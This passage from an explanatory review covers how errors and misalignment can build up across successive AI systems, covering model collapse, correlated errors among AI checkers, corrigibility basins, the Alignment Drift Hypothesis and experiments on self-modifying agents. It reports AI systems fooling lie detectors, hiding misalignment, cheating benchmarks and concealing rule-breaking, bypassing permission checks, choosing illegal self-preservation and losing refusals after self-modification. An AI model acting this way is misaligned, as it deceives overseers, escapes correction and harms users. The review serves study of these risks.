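Linear drift can still cause a sudden failure. Suppose the original utility function assigns clean water a value of 1 and foul water 0, and each successor values clean water 0.01 less and foul water 0.01 more than its predecessor. The 49th successor values them at 0.51 and 0.49, so if it optimises perfectly, the town's water is still always clean. The 50th is indifferent, and the 51st prefers foul water and loses all 100 points. The earlier limit for a wrong utility function, 2ε/(1 − γ), gives the same turning point. With γ = 0.99, it grows by 2 points per handover and reaches 100 at the 50th.

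Like the bound for a wrong utility function, the bound of tδ fails if a single handover causes a large change in even one rare situation. In that situation, the distance can go from 0 to 1 in one handover, even though the average change is tiny.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Research on *imitation learning*, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations, has precise results on how errors compound. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the system to predict what the expert would do in the situations the demonstrations cover. Suppose its predictions in those situations are wrong with probability ε per step, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the system's total penalty over T steps is then at most T²ε more than the expert's. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning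 and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that losses can grow faster than the length of a run because a learner may never get back on track after its first mistake. It is then in situations that the expert never demonstrated, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong. If the chance of a first mistake at each step is ε = 0.001, the learner in this worst case gets an average of 4.9 steps wrong in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, almost four times as many. If each mistake affected only one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

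Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations, add the answers to the data and retrain on everything.
4. Repeat, and keep the best policy.

The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner's own policies lead to, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. If a mistake cannot be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. If the effects of a mistake are multiplied by a factor a < 1 at each step, u is at most proportional to 1/(1 − a), as in the first case of the recursion.

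Growth with the length of the run isn't inevitable even if the expert gives no further help. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse behaviour cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, the standard training objective for language models, which penalises a system for giving the expert's actual choice a low probability. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the lost reward is at most

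$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2N/p)}{n}$$

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, N the number of candidate policies, n the number of demonstrations, and p the probability that the bound fails. The number of steps doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and p = 5%, the learner loses at most 8.5% of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If every step earns its own reward, R itself grows with the length of the run, and the loss grows linearly.

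The proof counts the runs in which the learner departs from the expert at any point. Until the first departure both are in the same situations, so the share of such runs is the same whichever is acting. The result assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that each candidate uses largely the same rule at every step. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, ln N grows with the length of the run, and the quadratic growth returns when every step earns a reward.

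For continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, error can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this even for very stable systems, in which disturbances die out exponentially both when the system runs on its own and when the expert controls it. Let ε be the error that a learner can achieve on the expert's own runs. For some of these systems, after H steps, the error of any learner with a smooth and simple policy is at least a constant times $1.05^H \varepsilon$, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor of 1.05 is the same 5% amplification as in the last row of the table.

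The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations, and control that stabilises one destabilises the other. The factor a therefore depends on both the learner and its world, and a world that damps the expert's errors may amplify the learner's. In a simulation of such a system, the learned policies produced smaller errors than doing nothing at first, but larger errors in the long run.

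Simchowitz and colleagues also describe cases where the error does not grow exponentially. If the learned policy and the system are stable together, the error is at most a fixed multiple of the training error, which again contains a factor of the form 1/(1 − a). Sufficiently varied demonstrations also prevent exponential growth, and policies that commit to several actions at a time avoid it in this particular construction. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

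These bounds all apply to one fixed learner acting many times, but in a chain of successors the learner changes. The mechanism probably carries over. A successor with slightly different goals may steer into situations that its makers never tested, where its goals could differ much more. The bounds don't carry over directly, because they measure wrong actions and the resulting losses, and a successor with the wrong goals can act correctly for a long time. DAgger also needs an expert who stays reliable throughout. For values, that expert must still hold the original goals, be able to apply them to new situations, and not have come under the successor's influence.

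### Learning from a predecessor's output

A chain of successors more closely resembles *model collapse*, a decline that can occur when each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe two stages in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare kinds of data disappear first, and later the output loses most of its variety and its resemblance to the original data. They trace the errors to finite samples, models too limited to represent the data, and imperfect training procedures.

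Finite sampling alone is enough to make errors accumulate. Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in 1,000 and a generation produces 1,000 samples. There is a 37% chance that the outcome doesn't appear among them. If it doesn't, the next generation gives it a probability of zero. Sampling errors average zero, but later errors can't bring the outcome back. If the process continues with samples of the same size, eventually only one outcome remains.

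Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for normal distributions, with each generation fitted to samples from the last. The fitted distribution's spread shrinks to zero with probability 1, while its expected squared distance from the original grows without limit. Part of this growth is a random walk in the mean. With 100 samples per generation, the root-mean-square error of the mean after 100 generations is one standard deviation of the original data. In an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model, performance fell when each generation was trained only on the previous one's text, but the decline was minor when every generation also received a random 10% of the original data.

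It matters a great deal whether new data replace the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare the two cases for linear regression. If each generation's data replace the previous data, the expected squared error after n generations is n times that of the first, so the distance grows with √n. If the data accumulate, the multiplier is

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

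After 100 generations, the typical distance is ten times the initial one with replacement but only 1.28 times with accumulation. With accumulation, old errors persist, but each new error adds less than the one before because the i-th generation supplies only a fraction 1/i of the data.

This protection is weaker against errors that all point in the same direction. In the same model, a constant bias in each generation's data would add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … times its initial effect. The total reaches 5.2 times the initial effect after 100 generations and keeps growing slowly without limit.

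Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories. Replacing the data made the models worse, while accumulating it left them as good as before or slightly better. In a model that generated pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Fresh original data can remove the error entirely. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study accumulating data from a normal distribution, where each new batch mixes real and generated samples and the model can't tell them apart. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when the following sum is infinite:

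$$\sum_{t} (\text{real fraction of batch } t) \times (\text{share of batch } t \text{ in all data so far})$$

Any fixed fraction of real data above zero is enough for convergence. With batches of equal size, the second factor falls roughly as 1/t, so a fraction of real data that also falls as 1/t is too small, while one that falls as 1/ln t is enough. Convergence can still be very slow. It is slower than the best possible rate once more than half of each batch is generated, and when 90% is generated, halving the error in the mean takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds.

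These results are less contradictory than they look, because researchers define "model collapse" differently. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict, and argues that people have turned a complex question into an oversimplified threat.

The loss of rare cases is the part most relevant to values. Suppose the waterworks should leave enough water for the fish during a drought. If successors learn mainly from their predecessors' everyday decisions, they could lose this commitment after a few wet years, and their everyday performance wouldn't reveal the loss. The obvious counterpart to accumulation is to keep the makers' original judgements in every successor's training data.

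But the theorems assume a fixed truth from which people can always draw more samples. Old judgements don't cover new situations, and makers who have changed their minds for good reasons wouldn't want their old judgements to count as much as before. The models in the proofs also fit whatever data they receive, whereas an agent with its own goals might choose the data its successor learns from.

### Why shared errors survive averaging and voting

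Builders could have several models check each successor and accept the majority's verdict. Suppose each of three checkers misses a given kind of flaw 10% of the time. The majority then misses 2.8% of these flaws if the checkers' errors are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same ones.

Averaging has the same weakness. For k judgements whose errors have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of the average is

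$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. A panel of k judges is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which never exceeds 1/ρ. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve judges trained so similarly that ρ is 0.9 for their biases. Together they reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Their random noise still averages out, so the panel becomes more confident while staying almost as biased as a single member.

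Errors also build up faster when they are positively correlated. If the new errors from any two modifications have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total error after t modifications is δ²[t + t(t − 1)ρ]. With δ = 0.01 and a correlation of only 0.1, the typical error after 100 modifications is 0.33, compared with 0.10 for independent errors. In the long run, the typical error grows linearly with the number of modifications. Successors that share training data, or that had to pass the same flawed test, could easily have errors this correlated.

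Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using more accurate models as checkers may therefore make the checks less independent.

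Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of correlated errors on a panel of nine models from seven model families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Its majority was right 72% of the time, about as often as its best member, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

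A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. On a test of Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

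If all the models fail together on a share β of questions, choosing among their answers, even by picking the best model for each question, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds, across 67 models, that correlations between pairs of models underestimate β by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended questions.

Using checkers from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ accept the same false claim:

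$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1 p_2\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If two checks have error rates of 10% and 5%, the chance that both err is 0.5% if their errors are independent, 2.5% if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and at most 5%. In tests with 15 models, one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity gave a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method the share rose slightly.

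Disagreement between checkers doesn't reveal errors they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that the scores can't identify such errors without an outside reference or further assumptions. Gorbett and colleagues use logic as a partial reference. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, and if both models accept both statements, they must share an error. This test can't catch two models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. If a successor and all its checkers had learned from the same predecessor that foul water was acceptable, their answers would agree and contain no contradiction.

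## Whether a nearly aligned agent drifts away or is corrected

When successors learn mainly from one another, nothing corrects an error they all share. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) argues that the overseer's preferences can provide the correction, because an agent that starts close enough to those preferences will want successors that match them better. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) examine the opposite possibility, that an aligned system eventually becomes misaligned even though its developers keep selecting for alignment.

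### Successors that match the overseer better

An agent that wants successors with its own preferences passes on any distorted idea of what its overseer wants, and each handover may add to the distortion. A corrigible agent in Christiano's sense wants successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. It may know these only roughly, but even a rough understanding includes the overseer's wish for that understanding to become more accurate. A region of starting points therefore leads towards the same place, and he calls this region a basin of attraction. He compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, whereas others picture them on a balance beam.

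An agent at the waterworks might wrongly believe that the town doesn't care about the fish. If it wants to serve the town, it will build a successor that asks about the fish, or at least listens when someone mentions them. An agent that wants good sensor readings has no reason to do this, however close its behaviour is to what the town wants. The basin of attraction therefore corrects mistakes about what the overseer prefers, but it doesn't correct an agent that is pursuing something else.

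Omohundro treated a utility function that refers to itself as an odd exception to the rule that agents protect their goals. Christiano expects it to be the usual case for powerful AI, because overseers have preferences about whether an agent protects its goals. His agents serve the overseer's short-term preferences, so they switch off because the overseer wants them to. He thinks these preferences are easy to learn, since it takes little knowledge of people to predict that they dislike being misled. He is much less confident about an agent that pursues its own estimate of the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. A slight error in that estimate could make the agent and the overseer adversaries.

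In the recursion for accumulating errors, the claim is that a is below 1 for any agent within some distance r of the overseer's preferences. The agent then stays within that distance, called the basin, as long as no modification adds an error larger than (1 − a)r. If a is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the agent can take on a new error of 0.05 at every modification and remain in the basin. A single error of 0.6 would put it outside, where the argument no longer implies that it would return. Christiano worries less about slow drift than about single events that push a system out of the basin. He calls his account informal and accepts that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility. Builders would have to make such changes unlikely. Corrigibility that a system has learned from examples may also fail in unfamiliar situations.

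*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal. Nearly every other useful goal gives an agent a reason to defend that goal against change, but corrigibility doesn't, so an almost corrigible agent should help its makers make it fully corrigible. Harms doesn't expect this property to emerge from simply training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences, as Christiano's approach would require. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms noted that essentially no one had tested the proposal empirically.

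### Conditions for a basin

Dearnaley (2024), in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, lists three conditions:

1. The agent is willing to change the process by which it ranks outcomes, and stays willing after each change.
2. The changes aim at what humans want, so the agent must already care about that to some extent.
3. The changes bring it closer to alignment on balance, and never take it out of the basin along the way.

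The first condition conflicts with the usual argument for keeping one's goals. Dearnaley replies that an agent with any consistent ranking of outcomes would prefer to keep it, and the same would be true if the agent had a different ranking, so neither preference shows which ranking is closer to what the makers intended. A capable agent should therefore ignore both preferences and investigate which ranking is closer. That would take research on human preferences as well as engineering.

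Dearnaley gives a 23-step argument that could lead an agent to help correct its own flaws. It holds that living things get their purposes from evolution and built things get theirs from their makers. Because the makers of an early AI system were fallible and the technology was immature, the system probably has flaws and should help find and repair them. A reader objected in the comments that "purpose" can mean either the reason someone built a thing or the aim the thing itself pursues. An AI could accept that its makers had meant to give it a different goal and still keep pursuing the one it has.

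This objection seems right. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, will act on the 23 steps only if its current utility function already gives weight to its makers' intentions. The second condition therefore matters most. Dearnaley places part of the basin's edge where an agent's concern for its makers exactly balances its self-interest. An agent with slightly less self-interest would agree to have the rest removed, while one with slightly more would refuse. Language models learn from text by people, who evolved to be self-interested, so a model could easily start outside the basin.

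### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Clymer and colleagues define the Alignment Drift Hypothesis as the claim that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if these select for alignment using fixed, unreliable measures. In their scenario, an agent has a memory that lasts for months, and its attitudes shift as the memory fills. Its developers adjust the training until their lie detectors stop firing, but the agent later drifts again and they repeat the process. Each round removes only the agents whose misalignment is visible, so agents with hidden misalignment become more common.

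They compare an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room. Heat concentrated in a pot is unusual, and random motion spreads it out unless a burner keeps replacing it. In this comparison, selection for alignment is the burner, and a fixed measure of alignment is a limited supply of fuel. Developers already limit how long they train a language model against a fixed reward model, a second model that scores its outputs, because optimising this proxy for too long makes the true results worse.

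Clymer and colleagues then raise a problem with their own comparison. Developers catch visible misalignment, so a system would have to drift into misalignment that stays hidden, and that is an unusual arrangement too. Some asymmetry must make drift in that direction more likely than drift back. Their candidate is a *counting argument*, which makes three claims about the space of all possible settings of a model's parameters:

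1. Covertly misaligned models that perform about as well in training as aligned ones take up far more of this space than aligned models do.
2. Paths of good training performance connect the two kinds of region. Without such paths, training would push a drifting model back.
3. After many training steps, and other things being equal, a model is more likely to be in a larger region, wherever it started.

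They knew of no test of these claims. They doubted the first because existing language models don't seem to become covertly misaligned when nobody selects against it. The second would fail if a model could fool a detector only by damaging internal representations it needs for other tasks, since a ridge of poor performance would then surround the aligned region.

They raise no separate objection to the third claim, but that claim concerns where a model ends up, not how long it takes to get there. Suppose covertly misaligned models take up 999 times as much space as aligned ones. A process that moved freely at random through that space would eventually spend 99.9% of its time among misaligned models. But if each modification had only a one-in-a-million chance of moving the model out of the aligned region, the model would have about a 0.1% chance of having left after 1,000 modifications.

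### Two toy models of drift

To study the speed of drift, Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents that all start out aligned. Each agent has a fixed probability of becoming misaligned at any step, and any misalignment it develops is either detectable or not. At every step the developers replace the detectably misaligned agents with aligned ones, whose drift probability and detectability are drawn from values in the current population.

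In the simulation, alignment fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The decline slows because less stable agents are removed first. After 10 steps, most of the agents still aligned take longer than 10 steps to drift, and after 100 steps, most take longer than 100. The rate of drift at step t is therefore roughly proportional to 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like a logarithm, so the population loses about as much alignment between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 10 and 20.

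How much alignment is lost depends on the starting population. Drift soon slowed when very stable agents were common at the start, but much more misalignment built up first when they were rare. The model can't be used to test whether drift outpaces correction, because its rules never turn an undetectably misaligned agent back into an aligned one. The simulation therefore measures only how fast the number of such agents rises.

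The second model is of a single system in training and has four parameters: the system's capability, its alignment, and the bias and variance of the detector that measures its alignment. Training rewards capability plus the detector's reading, and occasionally gives a small push against alignment. The reading is

$$\min\big(1,\ (\text{alignment} + \text{bias}) \times \text{noise}\big)$$

where the noise averages 1. Training can change the bias, as it would if a model learned to think in ways that a lie detector doesn't pick up.

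The detector's reading depends on the sum of alignment and bias, so a training step that raises the reading raises both. Suppose there is no noise, alignment is 1, the bias is 0, and a push lowers alignment to 0.99. If training changes both parameters at the same rate, it restores the reading to 1 by raising alignment to 0.995 and the bias to 0.005. Half of the error remains, but the reading no longer shows it. After 100 such pushes, each followed by a correction, alignment has fallen to 0.5 and the detector still reads 1. Noise makes this worse, because false alarms cause training to increase the bias even when nothing pushes alignment down.

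Clymer and colleagues then added a penalty for bias, to represent the damage that fooling a detector might do to the model's other abilities. With a high enough penalty, the system stayed aligned. If the penalty is proportional to the bias and there is no noise, alignment falls only when the average push against it is stronger than the penalty's pull on the bias. A less accurate detector can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if it relies on representations that the model can't distort without damaging its other abilities.

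Clymer and colleagues' evidence from real systems is mixed. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developers hadn't trained it to be honest or harmless, produced mostly benign reasoning. In a small test of their own, Clymer and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on neutral instructions and found little change in how often it chose illegal ways to preserve itself. In GPT-4o-mini, such choices became more common and then less common, which they couldn't explain.

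They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of the language-model agents of 2025. Most of the misalignment they had seen looked like imitation of characters in the training text or behaviour that training had rewarded, not like goals a model had acquired by accident. They are less sure about later systems, which may hide misalignment better, change more because their memories are longer, or spread misalignment deliberately. But these systems could also do more of the detection.

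### How much correction is enough

EleutherAI, a research group, has modelled this race for AI systems that help build their successors. The model divides their work into cooperative work, which makes later systems easier to oversee, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee. Each kind tends to lead to more of the same. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative behaviour by accident. People and cooperative systems find and fix some of the uncooperative behaviour, whatever its source.

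The equations become simple if both kinds reproduce equally well, human labour is negligible by comparison, and a fix turns uncooperative work into cooperative work instead of discarding it. The uncooperative share q then settles where

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = k\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

Here k is the fraction of cooperative work that goes wrong by accident, and f is the fraction of uncooperative behaviour that fixes intercept. If k is 5%, the uncooperative share settles at 7% when f is 40%, 17% when f is 20%, and 49% when f is 5%. The starting share doesn't affect where it settles, so there is a basin of attraction, but even a population that starts out fully cooperative drifts to the same level instead of staying fully aligned.

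In the full model, f also changes, because uncooperative systems work on evading detection and more complex systems are harder to monitor. With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25%, above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. Either about three times as much monitoring or fixing known problems six times as fast would keep the share below 10%.

These figures are very uncertain. The central estimates treat all of today's misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which EleutherAI says is not yet true. If only a tenth of it is self-reproducing, the share ends up at around 1.5%. It will also be hard to tell from observation which path the world is on, because for every good path in the group's sample, there is a bad one whose visible misbehaviour always stays within two percentage points of the good path's.

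### When the visible faults run out

EleutherAI's model assumes that more effort improves detection. Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that this stops being true before the important problems are solved. Engineers improve a design by seeing a fault, understanding its cause and changing the design. Once they have removed every fault their tests can show, the process has run out of "fuel", and the remaining faults appear only under conditions nobody has tested.

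Gillen's example is a new kind of cargo ship. The builders can test it on a lake as often as they like, but it has to survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks and high drag show up on the lake, and the builders soon fix them. Most of the difficulty lies in the differences between the lake and the ocean. The builders have to estimate the greatest stress that waves can cause, work out how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately. They also have to allow for rust, salt, sand and the crew's mistakes. If they only changed the design until each visible problem went away, without understanding the problem, the ship would have no chance of surviving the storm.

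For an AI system, the lake corresponds to a laboratory where it has little power and has not yet thought about improving itself. The ocean corresponds to the same laboratory after the system has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and examined its own motives. Gillen illustrates what might change with examples from human psychology. People can have a wish that they never notice because they could never act on it. They may drop habits that pleased their parents once they consider carefully whether they endorse them. Someone who behaves well by imagining what a wiser mentor would say may stop once they no longer think the mentor knows more than they do. Such flaws are hard to repair in machine learning because the easiest fix, training against examples of the bad behaviour, removes the behaviour without showing whether its cause is gone.

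Gillen considers several replies:

- **The system itself will report its flaws.** This is the core of the basin argument. But before the conditions change, the system is guessing about their effects just as its developers are.
- **Every problem solved still helps.** Gillen agrees, but expects the benefit to level off quickly, so developers need to know how much risk will remain at that point.
- **Developers can go through the change slowly and keep testing.** By then the system may be an above-human researcher that knows when it is being tested, and it could pass the tests without being corrigible.
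- **Developers can read its reasoning.** A system can't write down a motive that it hasn't discovered yet. It may also be able to weigh the consequences of writing a thought before it writes it.

In the comments, a reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage where the system notices that something is changing and says so while it still wants to help. Gillen conceded that this could happen with gradual changes, such as a growing sense that the overseer knows less than the system does, but expected many changes to be fast. Another reader compared this to people losing their religion, which often happens in stages over a long time. Both sides are so far arguing from analogies with people, but whether an AI system's motives would change gradually enough for its developers to act is an empirical question.

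In the discussion, Dearnaley defended a system that is uncertain about human values and learns about them by Bayesian updating. Gillen objected that such a system eventually becomes confident and stops deferring. Dearnaley replied that strong enough evidence can always change its beliefs. If people try to shut it down when it had put the chance of that at one in a billion, it should suspect that it has missed something and look for new hypotheses.

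The reply works for only some errors. If evidence is a billion times more likely under a new hypothesis than under the old one, it raises the new one from odds of a billion to one against to even odds. But no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero. Evidence also doesn't help if the system has a wrong model of people and interprets their alarm as confusion. People's corrections can then fix what the system believes about values, but not the rule it uses to interpret corrections, and Gillen expects the lasting flaws to be in that rule.

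The weakest part of Gillen's case is his estimate of the risk. He imagined many flaws that would pass every test, judged roughly how likely each one is, and concluded that the iterative path is almost certain to fail. He admits that someone searching for flaws this way may find many implausible ones and overestimate the danger. He reports some success in persuading Harms, whose proposal relies on the basin.

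### AI systems that correct other AI systems

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents can correct alignment failures. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means abandoning the truth to agree with a user. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

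The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. On all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

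The study is directly relevant to the second half of the drift hypothesis, since the agents optimised hard for fixed measures. Improvement did not generalise when they optimised for a single benchmark, but it did when they used several different ones, and scores in the simulated conversations rose with the benchmark scores. At this level of optimisation, the measures still tracked the intended behaviour. But every method started from the same original model, so the study did not follow a chain of modifications in which hidden errors could build up. The benchmarks also exist only because people had already recognised these failures, and in Gillen's example the agents' progress corresponds to becoming very good at fixing leaks on the lake.

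Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating by the agents. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid that they had broken a rule. The fixed benchmarks and the hidden test made this cheating easier to catch.

Many alignment questions have no benchmark, so developers would have to judge the agents' answers by other means. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that developers could then become convinced that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them. Developers would use the agents' research to estimate how safe the next system is. The forum version explains that the uncertainties in the individual results would be correlated, and that developers who overlooked this could get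 the overall estimate badly wrong even if no single piece of evidence was badly wrong.

People may not be able to catch such errors by reading the agents' work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of dense jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened. Some agents cheated openly when told to raise a score, and the researchers found it hard to predict which runs this would affect. The score also often failed to capture what mattered about the alignment question it stood for.

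## Experiments on self-improving language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have measured how language-model agents change when they retrain on their own output or rewrite their memory, tools or workflow. In most of these experiments, the agents became more likely to do harm, often while getting better at their tasks. None has found that this tendency grows exponentially, though most were too short to rule that out.

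*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026), a survey of this research, distinguishes a single failure from a harm that later versions inherit. Suppose two coding agents each find a way around a permission check. One does so once and keeps no record. The other saves the trick as a reusable skill, which changes how it will act later. It gets a high score for finishing the task and uses the skill again, and a model trained on its work might then learn the same shortcut.

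The survey also sets out what evidence each kind of claim needs. Testing an agent before and after an update can show that it changed, but not that the update caused the change. To show that errors accumulate, experimenters have to test many versions in a row. To show that a harm persists, they have to remove its original source and check whether the harm remains. Most experiments so far are before-and-after comparisons.

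### Four kinds of self-modification

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that retrained themselves, added to their memory, made their own tools or reorganised their workflow.

The retraining experiments used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. All the models tested, which had 7 or 14 billion parameters, gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after the training, although data generated this way need not contain anything openly harmful. One of the smaller models answered 59.5% of harmful requests safely after the training. A short course of safety training raised this to 62.75%, still below its starting level. SEAgent, a system that learns to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, also became less safe. After this practice it carried out harmful instructions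 it used to refuse and clicked on phishing sites it used to avoid.

The memory and workflow experiments left the model itself unchanged. In the memory experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked on software tasks for three rounds and wrote summaries of the strategies it had used. In the workflow experiment, a search program called AFlow ran for 20 iterations to find the best way to organise calls to another open model, Qwen2.5-72B, on coding problems. Shao and colleagues then tested both systems on 160 requests for malicious code. They also tried a simple remedy, adding a sentence to the prompt that instructed the coding agent to treat its memories only as references, and the workflow to consider safety when combining answers.

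| System | Requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, no memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| After three rounds | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| After three rounds, with the added sentence | 66.9% | 13.1% |
| Original workflow | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| After 20 iterations | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| After 20 iterations, with the added sentence | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The coding agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but successful attacks rose by only 20. The 25-point difference is a rise in cases where the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

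The workflow result may come from selection among attempts rather than a change in what the model is willing to do. The optimised workflow makes three separate attempts at each request and then combines them. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step could select a more detailed and more harmful attempt. If this step always chooses code over a refusal, and each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, the workflow would refuse only 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. The attempts were probably not independent, since the same request tends to get the same response, but picking from several attempts can remove most refusals by itself. Gong and colleagues propose measuring this selection effect separately, by comparing the average risk of all the candidates with the risk of the one chosen.

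The tool experiments measured how careless agents are, not how much they change. In one, eight models first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, for which they could build a tool. They then did a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In another, the experimenters hid malicious code in public software projects, and agents had to decide whether to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of these projects. When the prompt told it to check for safety, it refused 69%, so it could evidently spot many of the dangers but had not been looking for them.

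### Ruling out other causes

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, object that Shao and colleagues compared overall safety before and after self-modification but did not trace failures to particular changes. Some of the failures could be due to chance or to something other than self-modification.

The objection is only partly fair, because Shao and colleagues included a control in one experiment. They gave seven models memories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the ratings each action had received. The models acted against the interests of users or companies in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. For example, a medical agent whose memories favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. But the experimenters wrote the memories by hand, so the control shows only that a memory can mislead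 an agent. It doesn't show how often agents write misleading memories for themselves.

Das and colleagues built a benchmark in which agents modify themselves. Each agent works as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. It first does five ordinary tasks, with feedback and up to three attempts at each. During these tasks it may rewrite one part of itself: its standing instructions, the way it handles memory, or its tools and skills. The experimenters then switch off self-modification and give the agent five tests in which a habit that helped earlier could do harm. For example, one agent had built a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. An otherwise identical agent that was never allowed to modify itself takes the same tests.

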